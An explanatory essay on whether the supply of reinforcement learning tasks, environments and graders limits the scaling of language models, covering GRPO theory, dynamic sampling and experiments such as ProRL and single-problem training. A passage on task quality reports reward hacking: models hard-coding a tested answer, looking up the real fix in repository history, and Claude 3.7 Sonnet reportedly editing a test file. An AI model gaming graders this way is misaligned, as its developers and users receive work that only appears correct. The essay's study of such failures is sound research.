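# The supply of reinforcement learning environments and tasks as a limit on scaling

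## What environments, tasks and graders are, and what a shortage of them means

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system attempts a problem, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers used it for programs that play chess and Go before they applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of existing text. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the weights further.

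This second stage requires problems, a setting in which the model can work on them, and a reliable way to score the result, but no one has to write out correct solutions. Developers have put more and more compute (processor time) into reinforcement learning since 2024, and people in the field disagree about whether developers have enough good problems to justify it.

### A repository with a failing test

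Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI about the trade in reinforcement learning environments and tasks, give a code repository with a bug as their first example. A code repository contains a software project's files and their recorded history. The bug might be in a date function that returns the wrong day in leap years, causing one of the project's tests to fail.

The environment is the setting the model acts in: the operating system, the project's files, and the actions the model can take, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. A task is one objective set in that environment. It consists of a prompt ("dates after 29 February are wrong, please fix this"), a starting state (the repository with the bug in it) and a grader, the procedure that scores an attempt. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. In this example, the model might open the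 date module, change a condition, run the program, undo the change, try another and stop. The grader then runs the tests on the resulting files and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

Developers build such tasks from the histories of real software projects. The *GLM-5* technical report (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from pairs of bug reports and the code changes written in response. The pipeline works out how to install each project, runs its tests, and extracts two sets. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the repair and should pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, so they catch repairs that break something else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first openly described reasoning models, listed 8,000 bug-fixing tasks built from GitHub issues with failing tests.

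A single score is weak evidence of which choices were good, so the training program has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. This set of rollouts is called a group, and DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 repair the date function. The pass rate, the probability that a rollout of the current model solves the task, is then around 25%. DeepSeek's algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each success counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. The update makes the choices in the four successes more probable and those in the twelve failures less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the task contributes nothing to the update.

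The comparison only works if every rollout in the group starts from the same state. A repository meets that condition easily, because a developer can copy it as often as needed. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes on AI, points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a live shop does not, because Amazon would soon block a thousand agents repeating the same checkout. Developers therefore build simulated copies of websites and workplace applications, called software clones. They cannot make such copies for tasks like winning an election or running a company, even though the outcomes can be checked.

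Graders come in several forms. For a maths problem, DeepSeek's grader compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives an example in which the model must sort a list of apartments by price and report the first one. A short program then inspects the final state of the copied site and returns success or failure. Where no single right answer exists, a second model can score the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. DeepSeek avoided such graders for its reasoning tasks because models in training learn to exploit them, a failure known as reward hacking. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are plentiful in textbooks, because their correctness was hard to determine. A gradable task, usually called "verifiable" in the literature, is one where a machine can check success reliably enough for training.

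People use these terms more loosely than the definitions above suggest. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formal definition from reinforcement learning theory, a partially observable Markov decision process. This consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a rule for what the agent observes, and a discount on later rewards. Under this definition, the grader is part of the environment. According to Barber and Denain, some people in the industry use "environment" for one packaged repository with one task in it, while others use it for a whole collection. A spreadsheet clone may have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one, so a developer's claim to have "thousands of environments" means little unless we know what it counted.

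### Why tasks are unlike text

The text that developers needed for pretraining already existed, because people had written the web for their own reasons. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, ask the reader to imagine having to write the whole training corpus by hand before pretraining a model. Reinforcement learning is in something like that position.

Even when people have already written the problems, building graders for them takes work. Codeforces and AtCoder, two of the best-known programming contest sites, publish their problems but not their test cases. To build graders for such problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then threw out the tests that correct submissions failed and, from the rest, chose those that caught incorrect submissions.

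Training on tasks also takes far more compute than training on text. Toby Ord explains in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that in pretraining, the model has a token's worth of information to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a score. Sixteen long attempts at the leap-year bug yield only sixteen scores, each a one or a zero. A badly made task therefore wastes a lot of compute on top of the money spent making it.

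Programs and models can also build environments and tasks. Some of DeepSeek's logic puzzles were synthetic, and a program can generate puzzles indefinitely at whatever difficulty the developer sets (procedural generation). More recently, developers have used models to build the environments themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that generate the files, databases and mock services of simulated workplaces and then write tasks to suit them, which has produced thousands of environments. If this works as well as building by hand, the contrast with text is much weaker.

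### How the claim of scarcity arose

Tasks for training the first reasoning models were easy to find. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) notes that its largest gains came in checkable domains. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, along with 66,000 general prompts for which learned reward models scored the responses. Exams and contests had produced questions with answers for decades, but there was no comparable stock of tasks for office work or long software projects.

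By mid-2025 several people were writing that tasks had become the scarce input. In June Patel and AJ, writing for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, named high-quality data as a uniquely important resource for scaling reinforcement learning. The same month Barnett and colleagues predicted that developers would move to training across thousands of environments, and said this would require far more environments, and far more diverse ones, than were available. Kevin Lu made a related case in a July essay, which Barber and Denain cite for the view that scaling environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. Barber and Denain themselves call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", based on interviews with 18 people in the industry. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) write in *AutoGym*, a paper from Amazon, that progress is increasingly limited by the "gym" (their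 word for task, environment and grader together) rather than the learning algorithm.

Some of these authors have something to promote. Barnett and his co-authors wrote for Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments and training data, and Noronha and colleagues were presenting a tool for generating gyms. They may still be right, and people who build environments are well placed to know how hard it is. But environments could be hard to build without limiting training, and neither the essay nor the paper compares what a developer gains from more tasks with what it gains from more compute. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, argues in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that better environments do drive progress, but that companies have been acquiring them all along, so the existing trend already includes their effect.

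### Number, variety and quality

A shortage of tasks can mean different things. The simplest is that there are too few tasks at a difficulty the model can learn from. That number depends on the model as much as on the stock of tasks, so it can fall as models improve even if no tasks are removed. Noronha and colleagues gave two models eight attempts at each of 300 tasks written by human experts, then sorted the tasks by average score. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model, 40% of the tasks were easy (an average of 0.8 or more) and 20% fell in the middle band, between 0.3 and 0.8. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, 66% were easy and only 12% (about 37 tasks) fell in the middle band. This was an evaluation, not a training run, and some of the hard tasks might move into the middle band as a model improved.

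A developer could fix that shortage and still lack variety. A model trained to fix small bugs in ten thousand repositories would have plenty of tasks, but it might not get better at filing expense reports. Adding tasks within the same environments is called task scaling, while adding environments with different rules, tools or kinds of problem is called environment scaling. How much environment scaling matters depends on transfer, the extent to which training in one domain improves performance in another. If transfer were strong enough, a large number of coding tasks would prepare a model for every domain, and variety would hardly be a constraint.

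The quality of tasks and graders matters too. In the leap-year task, the tests might check only one date, so that a model can pass by writing that date's answer into the code. They might reject a sound repair because it words an error message differently. The copy of the repository might include later history, where the model can look up the real fix, a form of cheating that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described. Or the model might edit the test file, as an outside evaluator caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing, according to Patel and AJ. In each case the grader still returns a definite score, and training on that score reinforces the wrong behaviour or discourages the right one.

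Li and colleagues list four criteria for evaluating environments: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real setting. They report that methods for checking correctness are well established but that the other three criteria remain under-researched. Developers can therefore detect a broken environment more easily than they can detect that many working environments teach much the same thing.

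Spending to relieve one of these shortages can worsen another. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that making more tasks on a fixed budget means spending less on each, which makes them less informative on average and narrower in range. Developers can also do the reverse and use fewer, more carefully chosen tasks. One stage in the training of Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but Patel and AJ stress that these were heavily selected. The pairs had to be new to the model, as hard as possible while still within its ability, and spread over many subjects, so the pool of candidates was presumably much larger.

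### When supply is the binding limit

The supply of tasks is the binding limit on a model in training if spending a sum of money on more compute for the existing tasks would improve the model little, and spending it on more or better tasks would improve it more. The extra compute could be used for larger groups, more passes through the task set, or longer rollouts. In symbols, if P(C, T) is the model's performance after spending C on compute and T on tasks, supply is the binding limit when ∂P/∂C is close to zero and ∂P/∂T is clearly larger. This test is stricter than asking whether developers want more tasks, since any developer would take more good tasks if they were free.

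Both halves are necessary. If neither kind of spending helps, the limit is something else, perhaps the pretrained model or the learning algorithm. If extra compute still improves performance substantially, tasks aren't the binding limit, even if more of them would also help. P also has to be performance on tasks outside the training set, preferably in held-out environments (ones the developer kept out of training altogether), since a model can raise its score on familiar tasks by memorising answers or fooling graders.

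About 8,200 steps into training R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a significant jump in performance to the change. More compute per attempt still improved the model at that point, which is evidence against supply being its binding limit in early 2025. This is only half of the test, because the run doesn't show how much the model would have improved if DeepSeek had spent the same money on new tasks.

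Whether a shortage of tasks limits a developer can change as its spending changes. Erdil and colleagues treat tasks and compute as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, so a developer who spends heavily on one and skimps on the other wastes most of the money. If they are right, a company that doubles its compute without adding tasks becomes more likely to be limited by them, while buying a large batch of good environments makes that less likely. The same company might also have plenty of coding tasks but be badly short of accounting tasks.

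People often use "bottleneck" to mean a limit on suppliers' growth rather than on model training. One founder told Barber and Denain that the founder's company could not earn more revenue because it was difficult to produce more tasks at the required quality. That is good evidence that supply expands slowly. It does not show whether the customer's next training run would have gained more from those tasks than from extra compute, which the founder was in no position to measure.

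## Theory: when a task still teaches a model something

DeepSeek compared the rollouts in a group using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the expected score on a task. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't have to train the second model, but it learns only from differences in score within a group.

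### The advantage

A rollout's advantage is its adjusted score, which in the leap-year example was about +1.7 for a success and −0.6 for a failure. With r_i for the score of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation taken over the group, the formula is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

For each rollout, the program computes the change in the weights that would make that rollout more probable and multiplies it by the advantage. It then adds up the results.

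Suppose scores are 0 or 1 and a fraction q of the group succeeds. The average is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so each success gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)). When all the scores are equal, each one equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the group's scores add nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also 0 in this case, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Some developers also penalise the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that only this penalty still affects the weights in these groups.

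### The chance of a mixed group

A task is useful in a given step only if its group is mixed, with at least one success and at least one failure. If the pass rate is p and the G rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a pass rate of 2%, about 15% of groups of 8 and 73% of groups of 64 contain both passes and failures. The figures are the same at a pass rate of 98%. At 0.1%, only about 6% of groups of 64 contain both. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the same reasoning to define a threshold below which most groups give no signal. The threshold is a pass rate of about 8% for groups of 8 and 1% for groups of 64.

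A developer can make some hard tasks usable by using more compute on each. At a 2% pass rate, getting one mixed group (one with both successes and failures) takes about 54 rollouts on average with groups of 8, and about 88 with groups of 64, though the larger groups often contain several successes. At a 0.1% pass rate, it takes over 1,000 rollouts. No group size helps if the model never solves the task.

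These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave two small Qwen models 50 attempts at each of 1,000 maths problems. The smaller model failed every attempt on 34% of them, and the larger on 25.8%. But a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 50 more than a third of the time, so some of these problems were probably just hard.

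### Why tasks near 50% give the most signal

When scores are 0 or 1, their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.02 at 2%, and zero at 0% or 100%. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) calls this variance learnability and relates it to how much a model can improve. For a small update, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared size of the gradient, the vector used to update the weights. Under some assumptions about how the terms correlate, the squared size of the gradient is at most the variance times a factor that depends on the model. If that factor is the same for a task with a 2% pass rate and one with a 50% pass rate, the most a model can gain in one step from the 2% task is about a thirteenth of the most it can gain from the 50% task. These are upper limits, so a task with a 50% pass rate may still teach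 the model very little.

Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound of 4N·p(1 − p) on the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate from N rollouts when the pass rate p is under 25% or over 75%. However, their preprint carries a notice from September 2025 that it contains an issue they are investigating and that its results may change.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, also derive p(1 − p), but from the distance between the current model and the best model it could become on a task, given a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting point. They give p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on that distance. The bound peaks at 50%, which would imply that the model has most to gain from tasks it solves half the time. But the expression is only the first term of a series and is accurate only when β is large,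 whereas *DeepSeek-R1* gives β as 0.001 for R1-Zero. At that value, the exact formula of Bae and colleagues puts the distance at about 499 for a 50% task, far below the supposed minimum of 125,000. It gives about 985 for a 1% task, as one would expect, since the model has more left to learn on the harder task. The arguments about single steps are a better reason to prefer tasks of middling difficulty, because this distance measures how much the model has left to learn.

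GRPO complicates those arguments because, as Foster and colleagues note, dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on learnability. In any mixed group of 16, the squared advantages add up to 16 however many rollouts succeed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adds that the total positive weight in a group still peaks when half the rollouts succeed. That total is 8 with eight successes out of 16 and 3.9 with one. A hard task that produces a single success therefore gets about half the positive weight of an ideal task, but its main disadvantage is that it rarely produces a mixed group.

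Bae and colleagues also tested filtering on a 3-billion-parameter model, averaging its scores over five maths benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO reached 26.3%. Dropping unmixed groups and replacing them gave 27.3%, and keeping only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% gave 30.1%. Both gains fit the theory, but they are small. Dropping only the never-solved tasks lowered the average to 24.9%, which the theory doesn't predict, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

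### How a pool runs down

This example uses an invented pool of 10,000 tasks in five bands. For simplicity, every task in a band has the same pass rate. The developer uses groups of 16. "Usable" is the number of tasks expected to give a mixed group in one pass through the pool, counted once before the model improves and once after.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Tasks before | Usable before | Tasks after | Usable after |
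|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 3,000 | 48 | 2,000 | 32 |
| 5% | 56% | 2,000 | 1,120 | 700 | 392 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 800 | 800 |
| 95% | 56% | 1,500 | 840 | 1,500 | 840 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 1,000 | 16 | 5,000 | 79 |
| Total | | 10,000 | about 4,520 | 10,000 | about 2,140 |

The usable share falls from 45% to 21%. Every task that started at a 50% or 95% success rate is now at 99.9%. Of the nearly impossible tasks, 700 have risen to 5% and 300 to 50%. These 1,000 tasks now supply about 690 of the usable ones, which doesn't make up for the losses among the easier tasks. Quadrupling the group size to 64 would raise the usable number to about 3,350, still well below what the pool started with using groups of 16.

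How quickly a real pool of tasks stops being useful for training depends on how often the model solves them at the start. *Composition-RL* (2026) tracked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 12,000 competition problems in the MATH training set. The share of problems that the model always solved rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 steps, then settled around 75%, while about 5% remained unsolved at step 250. That left roughly 3,000 problems that the model did not always solve, or fewer if the unsolved ones are excluded. *EP-GRPO* reports a slower decline on MATH. With groups of 8 attempts per problem, the share of groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training.

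A pool of tasks that starts out too hard can become more useful as the model trains on it. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Early in training, most of the unmixed groups were complete failures. The share of unmixed groups then drifted down, averaging 42% over the whole run. Better models can therefore increase the usable supply for a while if a developer has many tasks that are just out of reach.

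Developers can also adjust a task's difficulty so that the model can learn from it. *Composition-RL* combines easy problems into harder ones, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model partway through a reference solution to a problem it can't yet solve. These methods get more training from the same pool of tasks, but they need existing material, such as a worked solution.

### Dynamic sampling and its price

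*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed a remedy called dynamic sampling. The program draws a batch of tasks, runs a full group of rollouts on each, and throws away the groups in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. It keeps drawing until the batch is full, then updates the model. Every group in the update contains both successes and failures, so the amount of signal per update no longer shrinks as the model improves.

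*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of tasks that pass this filter the effective prompt ratio. The lower the ratio, the more rollouts each update needs. Yu and colleagues used 512 tasks per batch and 16 rollouts per task, or 8,192 rollouts per batch. Filling that batch from the invented pool above would take about 18,000 rollouts at the start and about 38,000 after the model had improved.

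Yu and colleagues say the extra sampling barely affected total training time, because each step in their system already had to wait for the longest rollouts and the model needed fewer steps. When they added dynamic sampling to their other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 42 to 50. Others found the extra computation more significant. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trained a small model to predict which tasks would be useful, and matched dynamic sampling with up to 69% fewer rollouts and 28–47% less training time. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a smaller comparison, found that dynamic sampling required more computation without improving accuracy.

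Zhang and colleagues try to save rollouts by running 4 to 8 on each task first and completing the group only if these include both successes and failures. But if the model solves a task 2% of the time, a screen of 8 rejects it 85% of the time, so part of the saving comes from skipping hard tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a similar objection to dynamic sampling with a fixed group size, arguing that it pushes training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty and may limit the model's progress on problems at the edge of its ability. The paper proposes varying the number of rollouts from task to task instead.

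Dynamic sampling doesn't add tasks to the pool, but up to a point it lets a developer make up for a shortage of usable ones by using more compute. One pass through the invented pool fills almost nine batches at the start but only four later, after which the developer must repeat tasks. Foster and colleagues had a milder shortage with a set of grade-school maths problems. They normally searched four times as many candidates as they needed, but when accuracy on the training problems neared 95%, they had to search eight times as many to find enough useful ones.

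### Transfer, partial credit and wrong grades

The pass rate describes one task at a time. Two tasks with 50% pass rates may be near copies, so that learning one makes the other redundant, or a single task may teach something the model can use in hundreds of others. Learnability can't distinguish these cases, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. They also took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had heavy reinforcement learning and trained it further on questions from its existing dataset that still had high learnability. There were plenty of these questions, but the model barely improved. A count of usable tasks may therefore overstate how much useful training is left.

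The derivations above also mostly assume scores of 0 or 1. If a grader awards 0.3 for passing some of the tests, rollouts in a group can score differently even when none solves the task, so hard tasks become useful sooner. Bae and colleagues extend their analysis to such scores, and the variance again measures how much a task can teach. But graded scores also make it harder to tell when a task has become too easy. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) notes that a group can be saturated for practical purposes and still have a tiny variance. GRPO then magnifies the small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. If fifteen rollouts score 0.99 and one scores 1.00, the last gets an advantage of +3.9, the same as if it alone had solved the task.

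Finally, the theory assumes that a passing score means the model solved the task. A model guessing at random on a four-option question has a pass rate of 25%, and a group of 8 attempts will be mixed 90% of the time, although there is no reasoning to reinforce. GRPO gives large weights to rare successes, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that it does so even when the model reached the right answer by chance. Faulty graders cause the same problem. If the model can't solve a task but the grader wrongly accepts 2% of its attempts, dynamic sampling with groups of 8 will keep the task 15% of the time, and a lone false success will get an advantage of +2.6. With a correct grader, every attempt would score 0 and dynamic sampling would discard the task.

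## Experiments on reusing and exhausting a fixed set of tasks

### NVIDIA's ProRL runs

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a method from the chip company NVIDIA for training a model on the same tasks for far longer than usual. NVIDIA applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating long worked solutions. The training used 136,000 tasks in maths, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with groups of 16 and dynamic sampling. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, put the training time at over 20,000 hours on H100 chips.

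*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model improved for about 3,000 steps, after which its maths scores levelled off and then fell with further training. Lu and colleagues trained the model for another 1,100 GPU hours on the same tasks, and its scores rose by 0.63 percentage points in maths, 0.95 in coding and 0.13 in science. They also found that only about 25% of the tasks, roughly 34,000, still gave a mixture of successes and failures. The model therefore stopped improving long before it ran out of tasks that were usable in the sense of the previous section.

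Lu and colleagues applied the same recipe to a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which levelled off much sooner, after about 300 steps. They then continued the training twice, once with the original tasks and once with new tasks added.

| Benchmarks | Before training | After 333 steps | 156 more steps, same tasks | 270 more steps, new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of six) | 68.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
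| Coding (average of six) | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 60.3 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |

The run with new tasks was longer, but the other run was already losing ground in maths and science when it ended.

### Restarting a saturated run

Liu and colleagues restarted the 1.5-billion-parameter model without adding any tasks. They raised the group size from 16 rollouts to 512, and the maths scores began to climb again. This may be partly because more groups contained both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 99.9%, the larger group size raises the chance of this from 1.6% to about 40%.

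*BroRL* gives a different explanation. An update makes the correct tokens in the sample more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but it also shifts the probability of every unsampled token. Some of those are correct and can become less probable. A larger sample leaves less probability on unsampled tokens. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small samples made some correct tokens less probable, and very large samples eliminated these losses.

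Liu and colleagues report that larger groups gave better results for the same training time, even though they require more attempts per task. Dynamic sampling discarded fewer groups, and the hardware generated text almost twice as fast because it could process more attempts at once. They also doubled the context window to 16,384 tokens for the training after the plateau, which could account for some of the improvement if the comparison run with groups of 16 didn't get the same change. Even so, the result is evidence that the supply of tasks was not what limited ProRL when it levelled off, since using compute differently on the same tasks still helped.

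Lu and colleagues instead added tasks made from text that reinforcement learning normally can't use. Their sources were forum solutions to olympiad problems (including proofs), coding problems without tests, and free-form questions from science textbooks. GPT-5 removed a few important steps from each passage and wrote several plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained had to choose the original steps from nine options, so the grader only needed to compare two letters. This produced over 700,000 tasks.

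With three answer options, most of the maths questions were too easy for the ProRL model, because it could eliminate the wrong answers without working out the right one. When the options were removed and a second model judged the answers, the ProRL model failed over 83% of the questions on every attempt, largely because it did not follow the instruction to fill the gap and instead solved the whole problem from scratch.

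With the new tasks added, 1,100 GPU hours of further training improved the ProRL model by 2.71 points in maths, 2.12 in coding and 3.48 in science. Most of the benchmarks don't use multiple choice, so the model had learned more than how to answer multiple-choice questions. RLVE, which generates problems procedurally, did well in maths with a similar amount of compute but added only 0.62 points in science.

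Lu and colleagues also report that about 70% of the new tasks gave mixed results, against 25% of the old ones. This comparison overstates the new tasks' advantage, because random guessing among nine options would produce a mixed group of 16 answers about 85% of the time. The benchmark gains are much better evidence that the new tasks were useful.

The method also worked in cybersecurity, where the researchers knew of no open task set. They made 180,000 tasks from web pages and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them for 100 steps. The model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%, though most of the increase came from a gain of over 10 points on one multiple-choice test of threat intelligence.

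*BroRL* and *Golden Goose* share some researchers and start from the same plateau. Larger groups and new tasks both improved the model, but neither paper compares them at equal cost, so we can't tell which gives more improvement for the money. *Golden Goose* also doesn't report the cost of using GPT-5 to write 700,000 questions.

### Repeating problems

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how much repeating problems worsens results in a shorter run than ProRL's very long one. They trained Qwen2.5 models on maths and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong. In the repetition experiment, every run processed the same total number of problems, counting repeats, but some runs used a large set once and others repeated a smaller set. All the sets had the same spread of difficulty.

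Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted and did worse on the held-out problems. If the total number of uses, counting repeats, matched the full training set of just over 50,000 problems, then about 2,000 different problems were as good as 50,000, while 500 were too few. Scores from repeated runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a small loss from repetition could have gone unnoticed.

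This is encouraging for a developer with few maths problems, but the runs were brief. At 512 problems per batch, 50,000 problems fill only about 100 batches, and ProRL took 3,000 steps to level off. Early in training, a model can learn something from almost any problem, so it may not need many different ones, but it may still need them later.

The problems also came from one carefully filtered maths collection, where 2,000 examples may cover most of what 50,000 do. A set of 2,000 tasks from a mixture of office software, laboratory work and programming might not represent a larger set as well.

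### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to one problem. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 17.6% on six maths benchmarks before training. Training on a single geometry problem raised this to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for 1,209 problems and 36.7% for 7,500.

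The single-problem run used as much compute as an ordinary one. Each step contained 128 copies of the problem with 8 rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts, so the model attempted the problem about two million times over 2,000 steps. The run on 1,209 problems performed best after 1,560 steps, or about 165 passes through the set.

Another of the single problems is to calculate wind speed from the pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70, which is correct to the precision given, 57.8% of the time, and gave the reference answer of 12.8 only 6.3% of the time. Training on this slightly wrong reference answer still raised the average to 35.0%.

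Wang and colleagues then trained other models on the sail problem. The last column gives the gain from one problem as a share of the gain from all 1,209.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
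| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem nearly matched training on the full set only for the two Qwen base models specialised in maths. The percentages for the Llama and Qwen-Instruct models are very rough because they are based on gains of one to three points. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best on the same test benchmarks.

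Much of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues ran a version in which the grader rewarded any answer it could parse, right or wrong. This added about 11 points to the average across six benchmarks and 29 to the score on one of them, MATH500. In another run, they removed the grader's score and only encouraged the model to vary its output, and its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4% within 20 steps. The model could evidently already solve many problems but was failing to present its answers properly.

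Rewarding the correct answer still did better than rewarding a readable one, by 5.8 points on average and 7.4 on MATH500. Training accuracy on the single problem was close to 100% before step 100, but the average score of the model trained on the geometry problem kept improving, rising by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Almost every group should have been unmixed by then, but with 128 groups in each step, a model that fails one attempt in a thousand will still produce about one mixed group per step. Without the term that encourages varied output, the model trained on the sail problem improved little after step 150.

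These results and the damage that Tan and colleagues found at 100 repetitions can both hold, because they were measured against different baselines. Tan and colleagues compared heavy repetition with light repetition, while the headline gain from a single problem is measured against an untrained model. A run can improve the model a great deal and still do worse than it would have with more problems.

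### Do small sets only draw out existing ability?

The finding that one problem is enough seems to conflict with ProRL's model needing new ones. A common explanation is that training on a small set brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, and that going beyond these takes a larger and more varied set.

Several results support this. Training on a single problem worked best for models with plenty of unexpressed ability in maths. It worked less well for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write out long solutions. That model got worse after about 100 steps on one problem, but improved for longer on sets of 4 and 16 problems. NVIDIA used the same model for ProRL, whose much larger set supported thousands of steps, although ProRL also changed the algorithm to keep long runs stable.

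*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single maths or logic problem. This training worked where the model was already well suited to the kind of task. Both models barely improved on difficult logic problems that suited neither.

The evidence that larger sets take a model further is weaker. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, going from 1,209 problems to 7,500 added less than a point. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained Qwen3-8B Base on 25,000 real programming problems and then on 81,000. Both runs levelled off early, and the larger set brought no proportional gain. With no extra training, the smaller set plus 20,000 synthetic problems gave better results than the 81,000 real problems on most of the coding measures. The synthetic problems used different templates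 and input-output structures, which may have mattered more than their number.

*BroRL* also fits this account poorly, because it improved a saturated model further without new tasks. The size of a task set therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model can improve by training on it. A better explanation is that training stalls when the model's usual attempts at the remaining tasks no longer produce anything different from what it already does. New kinds of problems can fix that, and so can a much wider search on old ones.

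It is also hard to show that a model lacked an ability before training, because a model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still have a small chance of solving it. If training then makes the model reliable on that problem, researchers can disagree about whether it drew out a rare behaviour or taught a new one. This distinction matters less to a developer than whether the next batch of tasks raises scores on problems outside the training set.

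### Problems the model never solves

Difficult problems are the obvious place to look for further gains, and most task sets contain many. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each of 17,000 maths problems, and the model failed every attempt on more than half of them.

Sampling a larger group of attempts per problem helps if the model succeeds occasionally. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models, and the largest groups improved the models most for a given number of problems. When compute was limited, smaller groups worked better. Problems with a success rate near zero require a change to the model's behaviour or to the problem itself.

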